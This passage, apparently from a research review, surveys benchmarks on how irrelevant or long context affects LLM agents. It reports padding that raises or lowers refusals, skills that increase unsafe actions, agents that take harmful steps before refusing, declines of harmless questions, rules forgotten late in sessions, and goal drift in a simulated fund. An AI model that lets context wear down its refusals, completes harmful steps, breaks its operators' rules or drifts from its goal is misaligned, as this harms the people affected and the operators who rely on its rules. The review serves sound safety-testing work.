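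The size of the gain is less certain. The reported improvement for Qwen3-4B with random documents is 55.4%, but the eleven scores in that row give only about 25%. Qwen3-30B, the largest model trained, improved by between 2% and 7%. A team that uses a commercial model usually can't retrain it this way, so the only remedies here it can use are the prompts and the automated methods, which did little.

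### Newer models: stable averages, unstable answers

The models in NoisyBench date from 2025. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.20. Each model attempted every question from four datasets 20 times with 10,000 tokens of made-up words before the question and 20 times without them. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any dataset, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1.

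These small average changes hide larger ones on individual questions. Let Δ be the accuracy on one question with the added text minus the accuracy without it. If Δ is −20 points on a tenth of the questions, +20 points on another tenth, and zero on the rest, its average is zero, but the average of |Δ|, which the paper calls instability, is 4 points.

On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points overall but 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. GPT-5.5 lost 10.0 points on its worst tenth, and Mistral-Large-3 lost 53.2 on another dataset. Selecting the worst tenth after the fact always exaggerates the damage, so an estimate of random variation has been subtracted from these figures.

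The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation between models of zero on MMLU-Pro. A list of cases in which clutter misled one model therefore poorly predicts which cases will mislead another. Realistic clutter had similar effects. Of the four kinds of clutter tested on GPT-5.4, earlier questions and answers caused the most instability, more than random web pages or meaningless text. An agent that keeps the log of a finished task in its context has a similar kind of clutter.

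Most of these results come from models with their reasoning switched off. Even a low level of reasoning made GPT-5.4 much more stable, so the figures probably overstate the problem for agents, which typically reason before they act. In NoisyBench, a model's longer attempts at the same question were less accurate when the distractors were hard. This seems to suggest that more reasoning hurts, but a model may write more because it is already confused. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang set the level of reasoning themselves, so their result is better evidence about whether to turn it on. They also found that going from medium to high reasoning did not further reduce the losses on the worst questions.

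### Benchmarks closer to agents' work

Real documents often contain notes that read like instructions, such as "revise this paragraph" in the margin of a draft. A person asked to translate the draft would translate the note or leave it alone, but not revise the paragraph. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do the same, using a benchmark called DistractionIF. Each document contains three such notes, hidden in the text, and a model passes only if it does the task correctly, keeps the format and obeys none of the notes.

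On DistractionIF, larger Qwen3 models did worse. Without reasoning, the pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest model to 37.6% for the largest. On NoisyBench, larger Qwen3 models handled clutter better, although the gains mostly ended at 8 billion parameters. The results are compatible because the two benchmarks use different kinds of clutter. The clutter in NoisyBench makes an answer harder to find, which is a task larger models are better at. The notes in DistractionIF look like requests, and larger models may be better at recognizing requests and more likely to act on them. Choosing a more capable model could therefore reduce one effect of clutter and increase another. Leading commercial models generally did better than the Qwen3 models on DistractionIF, but all of them sometimes acted on the notes.

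*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on tool-using tasks in customer service, everyday tasks and search. On one set of customer service tasks, disturbances in the tool outputs lowered GPT-5.2's score from 0.81 to 0.61. Only some of these disturbances were irrelevant content. Others were failed calls, missing data and wrong information, which would also hinder a careful person. Wang and colleagues also tuned the disturbances to do as much harm as possible to a reference agent while leaving the tasks solvable. The scores therefore suggest how agents cope with unreliable tools under difficult conditions, but they are weak evidence of how agents handle irrelevant material left over from ordinary work.

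*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests seven models on 15 office tasks in simulated versions of services such as email and calendars. In one task, the agent compiles a schedule of final exams from course pages and messages. The request stays the same while the material the agent has to work with grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of the tasks at the shortest length, 34.0% at 128,000 tokens and 14.7% at the longest. GPT-5.2 fell from 72.0% to 21.3% over the full range.

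*LOCA-bench* is a good test of whether an agent can handle a large workspace, but it can't measure how much better the agent would do without the clutter. Much of the material it adds is part of the task, since a longer list of courses means more exams to schedule. The longest setting also exceeds the 200,000 tokens Claude Opus 4.5 can read at once, so the harness cut off the oldest text.

### From wrong answers to harmful actions

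Multiple-choice benchmarks can measure whether irrelevant context changes a model's judgment. They are inexpensive to run over thousands of questions, which makes them useful for comparing models or checking a new version. Because the model only answers questions and takes no actions, such as deleting files or sending email, these benchmarks can't test whether an agent would act on a wrong answer, notice the mistake at a later step, or be stopped by a permission check.

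The errors could also accumulate. If each step had an independent 2% chance of a wrong decision caused by clutter, an agent would make at least one such decision in 64% of its 50-step tasks. Some of those decisions would be harmless or easy to correct, so this is not an estimate of harmful actions. Still, a small drop in performance on single questions does not show that a long session is safe.

How a benchmark counts attempts also matters. Most of NoisyBench's datasets count a question as correct if at least one of eight attempts succeeds, which suits a test of what a model can do. But an agent that emails a customer's contract to the wrong person on one attempt in eight would pass by this standard and be unacceptable in practice.

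Even benchmarks with tools usually report only whether the task succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 74.8 to 40.0 on the shop tasks could mean that it stopped too early, asked needless questions or refunded the wrong orders, and a reader would need the logs to tell which. If refusals and harmful actions are the main concern, *AgentHarm* with added padding comes closer to measuring them than anything here.

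For other purposes, the best benchmark is the one whose irrelevant material most resembles what is in the agent's working context. *Context Rot* suits an agent that searches long documents, and DistractionIF suits one that edits or translates other people's text. NoisyBench covers the widest range and is best for comparing random text with hard distractors. Scores on all three depend heavily on the model, so a team should rerun the test on the model it uses.

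| Benchmark | What it adds | What it scores | Models tested | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-IC (2023) | One irrelevant sentence | Math answers | Codex, GPT-3.5 | Long contexts, tools |
| *Lost in the Middle* (2023) | 9 to 29 similar passages | Factual answers, by position | GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 1.3 and two open models | Tools, current models |
| GSM-DC (May 2025) | 1 to 15 unneeded quantities | Each line of working | Six, including GPT-4.1 | Documents, tools |
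| *Context Rot* (July 2025) | Long texts, up to four near-answers | Finding one sentence | 18, including Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 | Actions, refusals |
| NoisyBench (January 2026) | Random documents, random chat, hard distractors | Answers, bias, tool tasks | Seven, including Gemini 2.5 Pro | Neutral text of equal length, harm done by actions |
| *AgentNoiseBench* (February 2026) | Irrelevant, missing and wrong tool results, unclear requests | Tool and search tasks | 24, including GPT-5.2 | The effect of clutter alone |
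| *LOCA-bench* (February 2026) | Larger mailboxes, course lists and databases | Completed office tasks | Seven, including Claude Opus 4.5 | A fixed amount of real work |
| DistractionIF (May 2026) | Three notes that read like instructions | Doing the task and ignoring the notes | Qwen3 family, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and others | Tool calls |
| *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026) | Up to 10,000 tokens of unrelated text | Changes in individual answers | Eight main models, including GPT-5.5 | Tools, multi-step tasks |
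| *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (November 2026) | 1 to 50 distractors | Math, analogies and other answers | Small Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models | Leading models |

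## Unrelated documents: effects on refusals and unsafe actions

Unrelated text can make an agent refuse more harmful requests or fewer, depending on the model. Hadeliya and colleagues found both effects when they added such text as padding to tasks from *AgentHarm*, which require a model to use several tools in a row. They used the easiest version of the 44 harmful tasks, which includes step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, along with the tasks' harmless counterparts. The models could solve these tasks without padding, so a lower score with padding is unlikely to reflect the tasks' difficulty.

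In most tests the padding ran to at most 200,000 tokens, and it came in four kinds:

- random tokens
- passages of fiction
- articles and textbook passages on a related subject, such as the history of propaganda for a disinformation task
- descriptions of other tasks

A second model labeled each run as a refusal or not. Each run also received a harm score, with partial credit for each step of the harmful task that the agent completed. The same kind of score measures ability on the harmless twins.

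### Four models under padding

These are the results with random tokens after the request:

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | Fell from about 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the context limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond that |

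GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose from about 2 to about 17 on 44 tasks, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the model stopped refusing both of the tasks it originally refused, 17 tasks would have changed to refusals and 2 would have changed the other way, and McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.001 for that split.

GPT-4.1-nano's harm score fell to about a third of its original level, but this was probably not all a gain in safety, because its score on harmless tasks also halved. The share of harmful tasks it didn't refuse fell from about 95% to 60%. Multiplying the two changes (0.60/0.95 × 0.5) gives 0.32, so extra refusals and lost ability could together explain the whole fall. Lost ability accounts for slightly more of it, although some of that apparent loss may come from refusals of harmless tasks. At 800,000 tokens the model refused less often than at 200,000, but its ability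 had declined further.

By contrast, Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but Hadeliya and colleagues give two figures for the drop. In the abstract, its refusal rate falls from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens. In the results section, the rate halves, which would leave it at about 40%. The larger drop is best quoted together with the smaller one.

Either way, the fall doesn't show that Grok became more dangerous at that length. By then it scored zero on harmless tasks, so it was unlikely to complete harmful ones either. Shorter lengths are more concerning, because its refusals began to fall after 5,000 tokens of padding, while its ability collapsed only between 50,000 and 100,000. But after refusals began to fall and before ability collapsed, its harm score stayed close to the unpadded level, so the evidence of extra harm is weak even there.

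DeepSeek-V3.1 is the model that padding most plausibly made more harmful. Its harm score rose somewhat with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, possibly because it refused slightly less often, and its ability stayed largely intact.

The amount of harmful work GPT-4.1-nano completed also depended on the kind of padding. It completed the most with fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks. Fiction disrupted the agent least, which also left it most able to do harm. The results with other tasks are hard to interpret because some of those tasks were themselves harmful requests, so the model might have refused because of the padding. This padding also came with an instruction to complete only the main task and ignore the rest, which the other kinds didn't need.

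The performance of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast declined more slowly when the padding came before the request. Documents left over from earlier work also come before the request, so the results in the table probably overstate their effect. The results may better represent a long task in which tool outputs accumulate after the request, but real tool outputs are very different from random tokens.

### Refusals with no safety judgment behind them

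Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of the extra refusals. An experiment in Eliav's *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gives good reason to think so. Models read a reference book about fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, then answered questions that contained an error. For example, a question might state that a star is 500,000 kilometers wide when the book gives 412,000, and ask whether that is right.

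These questions are harmless, but the models declined to answer more of them as the book got longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 15.4% at 2,000 tokens to 78.8% at 512,000, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from almost none to 25%. Unrelated documents might have a smaller effect, because the book is a hard distractor that surrounds the answer with thousands of similar entries. But a team that saw refusals of harmful requests rise with context length in the same way could easily mistake this for growing caution.

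In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) observed this ambiguity on harmful questions. They tested five small open models using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and gives them to the model along with the question. They asked each of 346 harmful questions with no documents, with random documents, with documents on the same topic, and with a set that included the answer. They chose the documents themselves so that the quality of a search system would not affect the results.

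Random documents, on subjects such as arboretums, produced the safest behavior in all five models. The share of harmful questions that Gemma-3-12B answered correctly fell from 25.7% to 2.0%, and Ministral-3-8B's fell from 26.0% to 0.9%. But part of the change came from models replying that the documents didn't contain the information. For example, when Phi-4 was asked one question without documents, it said it wouldn't discuss harmful acts, but when asked the same question with random documents, it said the documents were about gardening.

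A model that declines for this reason may well help once it has the information. When one of the documents contained the answer, Ministral gave it for 90.7% of the questions, Gemma for 74.9% and even Phi-4 for 41.0%. A team that counts refusals should therefore record the reason for each, or at least separate "I won't" from "I can't find it". It should also include some harmful requests for which the context already holds everything the agent needs. Lee and colleagues found with NoisyBench that random text usually raised refusals, but they didn't separate these two kinds of refusal, so their result may have the same explanation.

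### Delayed refusals

A refusal label doesn't show when the agent refused. Hadeliya and colleagues call a refusal immediate if the agent declines right after reading the task, and delayed if it makes at least one tool call first. One *AgentHarm* task is to publish a made-up blog post about a man kicking a dog, generate a picture of the scene and email the story to CNN. An agent that refuses only to send the email is still labeled as refusing, even though it has already published the post.

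Delayed refusals made up a small part of the total, but their share grew with padding, especially for Grok 4 Fast. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that a long context makes it harder for a model to recognize a harmful task at the outset, so it stops only when it reaches the harmful step. They also point out that the early steps of a harmful task, such as a web search, are often innocent on their own. This would explain why delayed refusals happen, but not why padding makes them more common.

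The harm score partly accounts for this, unlike a plain refusal rate, because a run that ends in refusal still gets points for the steps already taken. For a deployed agent, it is better to log every action before the refusal and count the run as unsafe if any of them broke a rule. Searches before a refusal matter less than writes, because an agent can't take back a sent email or a published post.

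### Harmless instructions that fit a harmful request

Apart from the articles on related subjects, all the padding described so far was useless for the task. The skills that Zhang and colleagues tested are also harmless, but they contain instructions for the kind of task the harmful request involves. Across five models and three benchmarks, skills raised accuracy on harmless tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points and raised the unsafe action rate on harmful tasks by the same amount.

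The study gives paired counts for one model, Qwen3-30B. SafeAgentBench simulates household chores, and LPS-Bench covers long computer tasks such as editing files and changing system settings.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe | Change in unsafe runs | McNemar p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SafeAgentBench | 150 | 28 | 5 | +15.3 points | Below 0.001 |
| *AgentHarm* | 101 | 14 | 6 | +7.9 points | 0.12 |
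| LPS-Bench | 65 | 8 | 0 | +12.3 points | 0.008 |

The *AgentHarm* result alone could be due to chance. It is also weak evidence against an effect on that benchmark, since a test with these counts would reliably detect only a change of about 12 points or more. The overall finding is convincing because the unsafe action rate rose in all fifteen combinations of model and benchmark, by between 1 and 21 points.

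In the control runs described earlier, only the matching skills raised the average unsafe action rate. Random skills left it almost unchanged, and neutral text lowered it slightly.

The effects varied by model and benchmark. Neutral text lowered the unsafe action rate on every benchmark for four of the five models. It raised the rate on every benchmark for the fifth, gpt-oss-20B, with the largest increase on SafeAgentBench, from 25.0% to 33.9%. Random skills made little difference overall because they raised the average rate by about 8 points on SafeAgentBench and lowered it by about 6 on AgentHarm. The household tasks in SafeAgentBench involve a few simple actions, such as finding and slicing an object, so even a random skill may have been partly useful. GPT-5.4-nano had the largest drop, from 51.5% to 26.7% on AgentHarm. The study doesn't give paired counts for the controls, so it is unclear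 how many of the smaller differences would be significant under McNemar's test.

A skill typically has a description of its purpose and a numbered list of steps. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the matching skills, again with Qwen3-30B, to find out which text was responsible. They also replaced each skill with the log of the successful run it came from.

| Added text | SafeAgentBench | *AgentHarm* | LPS-Bench |
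|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 71.3% | 22.8% | 53.8% |
| Description without steps | 67.3% | 16.8% | 58.5% |
| Log of the original run | 70.7% | 24.8% | 60.0% |
| Steps without description | 78.7% | 35.6% | 64.6% |
| Complete skill | 86.7% | 30.7% | 66.2% |

The steps seem to matter most. The unsafe action rate was well above the no-added-text rate on all three benchmarks when the steps were included, but without them it was lower on two and slightly higher on the third. The logs describe the same successful work, but they changed the rate by at most 2 points on the first two benchmarks and by about 6 on LPS-Bench. This is mildly reassuring about leftover logs, but less so about agents that turn their logs into reusable instructions, as many now do to improve over time. When Zhang and colleagues let agents revise their skills through 100 rounds of feedback from harmless tasks, accuracy rose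 by another 9.6 points and the unsafe action rate by another 4.9.

A better remedy than removing useful skills is to have a second model check each tool call before it runs, without seeing the skills. With this check, the unsafe action rate of Qwen3-30B with skills fell to 44.0% on SafeAgentBench, 6.9% on AgentHarm and 20.0% on LPS-Bench. Accuracy on harmless tasks dropped by 3 to 8 points, but the agent was still more accurate than one with neither skills nor checks.

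### Long documents in chat

Experiments on chat models also suggest that text on the topic of a harmful request is riskier than unrelated text. They can't measure unsafe actions, but they cover far more requests and models. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,543 requests with web documents on the same subject, averaging about 5,400 words. For example, a request for methods of drug dealing came with pages about drug trafficking.

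All 16 models, which date from 2023 or 2024, gave safe answers less often with the document than without it. GPT-4o fell from 73.7% to 40.4%, Llama-3.1-8B from 74.2% to 13.4%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 89.9% to 77.7%. However, the scoring rule exaggerates the drop. To pass a case with a document, a model had to answer safely both when the request came before the document and when it came after. If Haiku were safe 89.9% of the time in each position and the two results were independent, it would pass about 81% of cases, so the rule could account for most of its decline. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives about 55%, so most of its decline must have another cause.

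To separate the effect of topic from that of length, Lu and colleagues gave four of the models 400 of the requests alongside random words, a document about a different kind of harm, or the original document, all of equal length. Each model was least safe with the original document. Topic mattered a great deal for the two GPT-4o models. The two Llama models had fairly similar results with all three kinds of text, which suggests that much of their decline came from having any long text.

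A second test varied the length of the text while keeping the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew to more than 8,000 words. The GPT-4o models became less safe mostly within the first 500 words and then changed little, so trimming documents from 8,000 words to 1,000 would have made GPT-4o barely safer.

An, Zhang and Dredze found a similar effect with much shorter texts (*RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, 2025). They asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five Wikipedia paragraphs that a search had picked for each question. Even when they excluded questions for which two other models agreed that a paragraph was unsafe, Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% without documents to 7.9% with them. GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6% to 11.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed (0.3% to 0.7%), and Gemma-7B became slightly safer.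 In one case, a model turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit.

Models given documents were also told to answer from them, and An and colleagues suspect that this request to summarize sources falls outside the situations in which the models learned to refuse. The paragraphs themselves may therefore not be the cause. Of the five models in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, only Qwen-2.5-7B had a clearly higher rate of unsafe answers when the documents were on topic but lacked the answer. Phi-4's rate rose slightly. Qwen would write that the documents didn't cover the question and then answer it anyway from what it had learned in training. When the documents were random, it wrote only that they didn't cover the question.

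By contrast, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, found that small models refused less often when given access to Wikipedia or web search. On one set of harmful requests, Wikipedia access lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate from 96% to 85% and Qwen2.5-3B's from 96% to 68%. They argue that the decline is largely independent of the retrieved text. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that random documents made every model safer. But the models in Yu and colleagues' study also became agents that decided when to search and what for. Some of the decline may come from that role, and cleaning up the documents would not reverse that part.

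### Frontier models

Most of the models above are small or old, so the effects may well be weaker in the agents that companies deploy now. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that were at or near the frontier at the start of 2026. It mainly studies harmful requests split into fragments, but one control condition is relevant here. In that condition, each of 100 openly harmful requests appears unsplit inside a text of up to 64,000 tokens, followed by a neutral question.

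No model fully carried out any request when there was no surrounding text. At 64,000 tokens, the average share of safe responses was still 95%. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 100%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 96%, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72% at 16,000 tokens and 55% at 64,000. A team that switches from a larger model to a smaller one in the same family to save money may therefore see quite different behavior.

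The good scores are limited evidence of safety. Any response short of full compliance counted as safe, so partial help and confusion improve a model's result. A model with no failures in 100 requests could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. The request also sits inside the document instead of coming from the user, which may make it easier to overlook or distrust.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026) tests agents that use tools over many turns, and includes newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol completed unsafe tasks in 2% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 4%, even though it also refused 17% of the requests it should have accepted. These rates of unsafe completion are low, but the benchmark doesn't compare the same task with and without irrelevant context, so it can't show how much that context contributes to them.

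None of these studies includes the leading models of late 2026, and none tests a tool-using frontier agent on the same harmful task with and without irrelevant text. A team can't use the results so far to predict even the direction of the effect for a new model. Random tokens raised refusals in one model and lowered them in another, and neutral text made four models safer and a fifth less safe. Effects that were absent at 5,000 tokens appeared at 50,000. The most consistent pattern is that harmless text is riskier when it helps with the harmful request or shares its topic. A team that can test only one kind of document should choose that kind, at the context length its agent reaches in practice.

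## Long sessions: leftover tool outputs, unused tool descriptions and forgotten rules

An agent that follows its rules for the first few turns of a session may break them later, even though the rules haven't changed. By then its context also holds old tool outputs, its own earlier replies and descriptions of tools it has never used. A test that sends a single request in a fresh session can't reveal this, so teams need to test the agent late in a session as well as at the start.

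### Testing late in a session

1. State the rules early, in the place where the deployed agent will find them.
2. Send a fixed series of ordinary requests, so that similar work accumulates in every run.
3. Make a final request that gives the agent a reason to break every rule.
4. Grade the response to that request rule by rule.
5. Repeat this in new sessions with the final request at several depths, including one near the start.

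The final request needs the most thought because it must give the agent a reason to break the rule. Asking for a summary of a log file doesn't test a ban on emailing outsiders, since even an agent that has forgotten the ban has no reason to email anyone. A better request is to get a contract approved by a customer's lawyer, whose address appears in an earlier message.

Testers can also run some sessions in which the user repeats the rules just before the final request. If the agent breaks a rule only without the reminder, it has probably lost track of that rule. If it breaks the rule with or without the reminder, the session's length is unlikely to be the problem. Testers should check that the rules were still in the context at the end, because compaction can delete them, as *Governance Decay* (2026) describes.

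### Gamage's test of eight rules

Yeran Gamage's *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports a test of this kind, run on 12 models in March and April 2026 with 4,416 trials in total. In each trial, the model investigates a simulated server fault. On turn 2 (a turn is one user message and the model's response), it reads a policy file containing eight rules. Three require every reply to open with "STATUS:", close with an audit marker and include the incident number. The other five ban bullet points, code blocks, headings, the first person and the word "however".

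The user asks for a few specific checks and then keeps telling the model to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user requests a detailed report on the incident, and a program checks that reply against all eight rules. There were usually 30 trials of each model at each depth in each arm. In one arm, the model has only the three tools it needs. In another, it also receives descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total, for up to nine turns before the report. These are the results for Mistral Large 3:

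| Turn | Obeyed bullet-point ban, no extra tools | Obeyed bullet-point ban, 20 extra tools | Included incident number, both arms |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 73% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 53% | 100% |
| 13 | 37% | 37% | 100% |
| 16 | 33% | 43% | 100% |
| 20 | 27% | 33% | 100% |
| 25 | 20% | 20% | 100% |

The paper's main result, the fall from 73% to 33% by turn 16, comes from the arm without the extra tools, so the ordinary work of the session was enough to cause it.

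### Safe turn depth

Gamage defines the safe turn depth as the turn at which compliance with a rule falls to 50%. Suppose compliance is *c*₁ percent at turn *t*₁, the last tested depth above 50%, and *c*₂ percent at turn *t*₂, the first one below it. A straight line between the two points gives

safe turn depth = *t*₁ + (*c*₁ − 50)/(*c*₁ − *c*₂) × (*t*₂ − *t*₁).

For Mistral and the bullet-point ban, the crossing point is 10 + (53 − 50)/(53 − 37) × 3, or 10.6 turns. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.0 to 16.7, more than half the tested range. The figure for Qwen 3.5 is 7.1 turns. The paper attributes both figures to the arm with extra tools, but Qwen's figure matches only the other arm. With the extra tools, Qwen's compliance never exceeded 13%, so there was no crossing point to estimate.

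The term "safe turn depth" is misleading, because an agent at that depth breaks the rule half the time. A team can replace the 50 in the formula with a rate it would accept, but at a threshold of 95%, Mistral would already be past its safe depth at turn 5. Turns also vary in length, and token count predicted failures better than turn count in Gamage's data, so Gamage suggests converting the result into tokens. Mistral's 10.6 turns correspond to about 15,000 tokens, which a coding agent can use up by reading a few files.

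### How far the result reaches

Gamage concludes that compliance with bans decays in long contexts while compliance with requirements persists. The evidence for such a clear split is fairly weak. Only four models have results for each rule, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, broke a rule in just 2 of its 363 trials. Nemotron's compliance with the bullet-point ban went up and down without a steady decline. Even in Mistral, compliance clearly decayed only for the bans on bullet points and code blocks. Qwen often left out the required audit marker, even at turn 5.

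Models normally use bullet points and code blocks in long technical reports, so the rules that failed may be those that go against a strong habit, whether they ban something or require it. Newer models also break requirements. In an example from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was told at turn 8 to write every response as a numbered list of exactly three items, but it answered in ordinary prose at turn 14.

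Gamage's explanation is that a rule receives less attention as the context grows, but the study did not measure attention. Gamage also considers another explanation, that each reply with the incident number gives the model an example to copy. A reply without bullet points gives the model no such example, and a reply with bullet points gives it a bad example.

All eight rules concern formatting, not safety. Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as "never disclose internal service hostnames", so both should decay in the same way. This is possible, but developers train models to protect confidential data and not to avoid bullet points, so models may follow bans on harmful actions for longer. The model also read the rules from a file, which it received as tool output, and tool output ranks lowest in the instruction hierarchy. The user told the model to acknowledge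 the rules, but it might have followed them for longer if they had been in the system prompt.

A model can break even a rule with practical consequences within a few turns. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* describes a shopping conversation in which GPT-5.4 learned at turn 9 never to recommend a product above $50, then recommended $349 headphones at turn 17.

Requirements and bans need separate monitoring even if Gamage's explanation is wrong. At turn 13, all of Mistral's reports contained the required incident number, but 63% also contained banned bullet points. A monitor that checked only for the incident number would have flagged none of them. In an office, such a monitor might pass an email that has a ticket number but went to a competitor. Each ban needs its own check, such as comparing every recipient's address with the company's domain.

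### Unused tool descriptions

The extra tools in Gamage's study were irrelevant to the server fault. Without their descriptions in the context, the share of reports that broke at least one rule, averaged over all 12 models, rose from 38% at turn 5 to 52% at turn 25. With the descriptions, it rose from 51% to 58%. The descriptions seem to matter most early on, when there is little else in the context.

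To separate the effect of length from that of content, Gamage gave two models 20 slightly longer descriptions of meaningless monitoring probes instead of the cloud descriptions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cloud tools raised the share of reports with a broken rule by 12.7 points, and length explained 38% of that increase. For Llama 3.3 70B, they raised it by 7.3 points, and length explained none of it. Neither model has results for individual rules, so this control can't show whether the descriptions weakened bans in particular. Gamage also didn't run the control on Mistral, the model with the clearest decline.

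Twenty descriptions is far fewer than the 58 in Anthropic's set-up, but even one can do harm. In an experiment from *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), two small vision models received the description of a tool for zooming in on images and were told not to use it. Average accuracy on six sets of visual questions fell from 48.4% to 42.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 53.0% to 40.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B. However, the tool was relevant to the questions, since Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.2% when it could use it. Its description was therefore more like a hard distractor than like the description of a calendar tool during a bug fix. The instruction not to use the tool may also have caused some of the drop.

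*OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for computer-use agents, suggests that seeing the available tools can help an agent rule out wrong approaches, even when none of the tools is directly useful for the task. Before removing descriptions, a team can check whether they help by running the same tasks with the full list and with only the tools those tasks need.

### Repeating old actions

Gemini playing Pokémon is a well-known example of an agent repeating actions from its own history. The tendency appeared when its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, which is still far below the model's limit of more than a million. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, connected the model to *Pokémon Blue* in March 2025. The harness recorded the model's actions in its context, summarized them every 100 turns and condensed the summaries every 1,000. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini looked for mistakes.

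Google's report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), calls this observation anecdotal. It doesn't count the repeated actions or compare the results with those from a shorter history. The agent finished the game on both attempts, in 813 hours on the first and 406.5 on the second.

*DeLoop* (2026) counts repetition. When Qwen3-8B worked with its full history, loops accounted for 2.3% of its first five steps and 13.9% of steps 15 to 19. Part of this rise is expected, because an agent has nothing to repeat at first and is more likely to reach the later steps on tasks where it is struggling.

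Replacing older steps with summaries made the loops worse. Qwen3-8B's loop rate at steps 15 to 19 was 42.8% with summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro got into a loop on 33.1% of tasks with its full history and on 61.9% of the same tasks with summaries. An agent that no longer has a record of a failed attempt may well try it again, so a list of failed attempts is relevant context.

### Errors that lead to more errors

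An agent's history may also contain its own mistakes, which build up in the same log but aren't benign. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such mistakes with simple addition. The model receives a list of words, each with a number attached. On every turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an old mistake doesn't make the next sum harder.

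Sinha and colleagues then edited the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. With an error-free history, the large models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones did, but they were not better at handling errors in the history.

Reasoning solved the problem in this experiment. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 even if every earlier total was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those totals. For models without reasoning, deleting the earlier turns also helped, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

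If one mistake in a long task makes the next more likely, the share of tasks with at least one mistake is the same as if errors were independent, but those tasks contain more mistakes. A test that records only whether a run broke a rule would miss this difference, so it is better to count violations too.

### Goal drift

A long history can also cause goal drift, in which an agent moves away from its overall goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated investment fund. In one setting, the agent's real goal was to minimize emissions, but it first had to maximize profits until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to sell the high-emission stocks and return to its real goal. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

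In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, although it sometimes failed to sell the old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps. The agents were generally more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy ones they should have avoided, so a test that measures only new actions would underestimate the drift.

Arike and colleagues also tested what causes the drift. When they replaced the first phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. They take this as suggestive evidence that agents drift more because they continue the pattern of their earlier behavior than because the context is long. But an agent that copied the random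 text would make no trades and still get the worst score, so the second result may partly reflect a general breakdown in the agent's behavior.

Newer models resist goal drift better, but some continue it when they inherit the history of a model that drifted. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that were given the goal of maximizing profits and then received messages urging them to care about emissions. Every model except GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after a 30-step run in which it had drifted. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to maximizing profits. In a harder version with a temporary goal lasting 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. The other models typically invested new money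 correctly but kept the old stocks.

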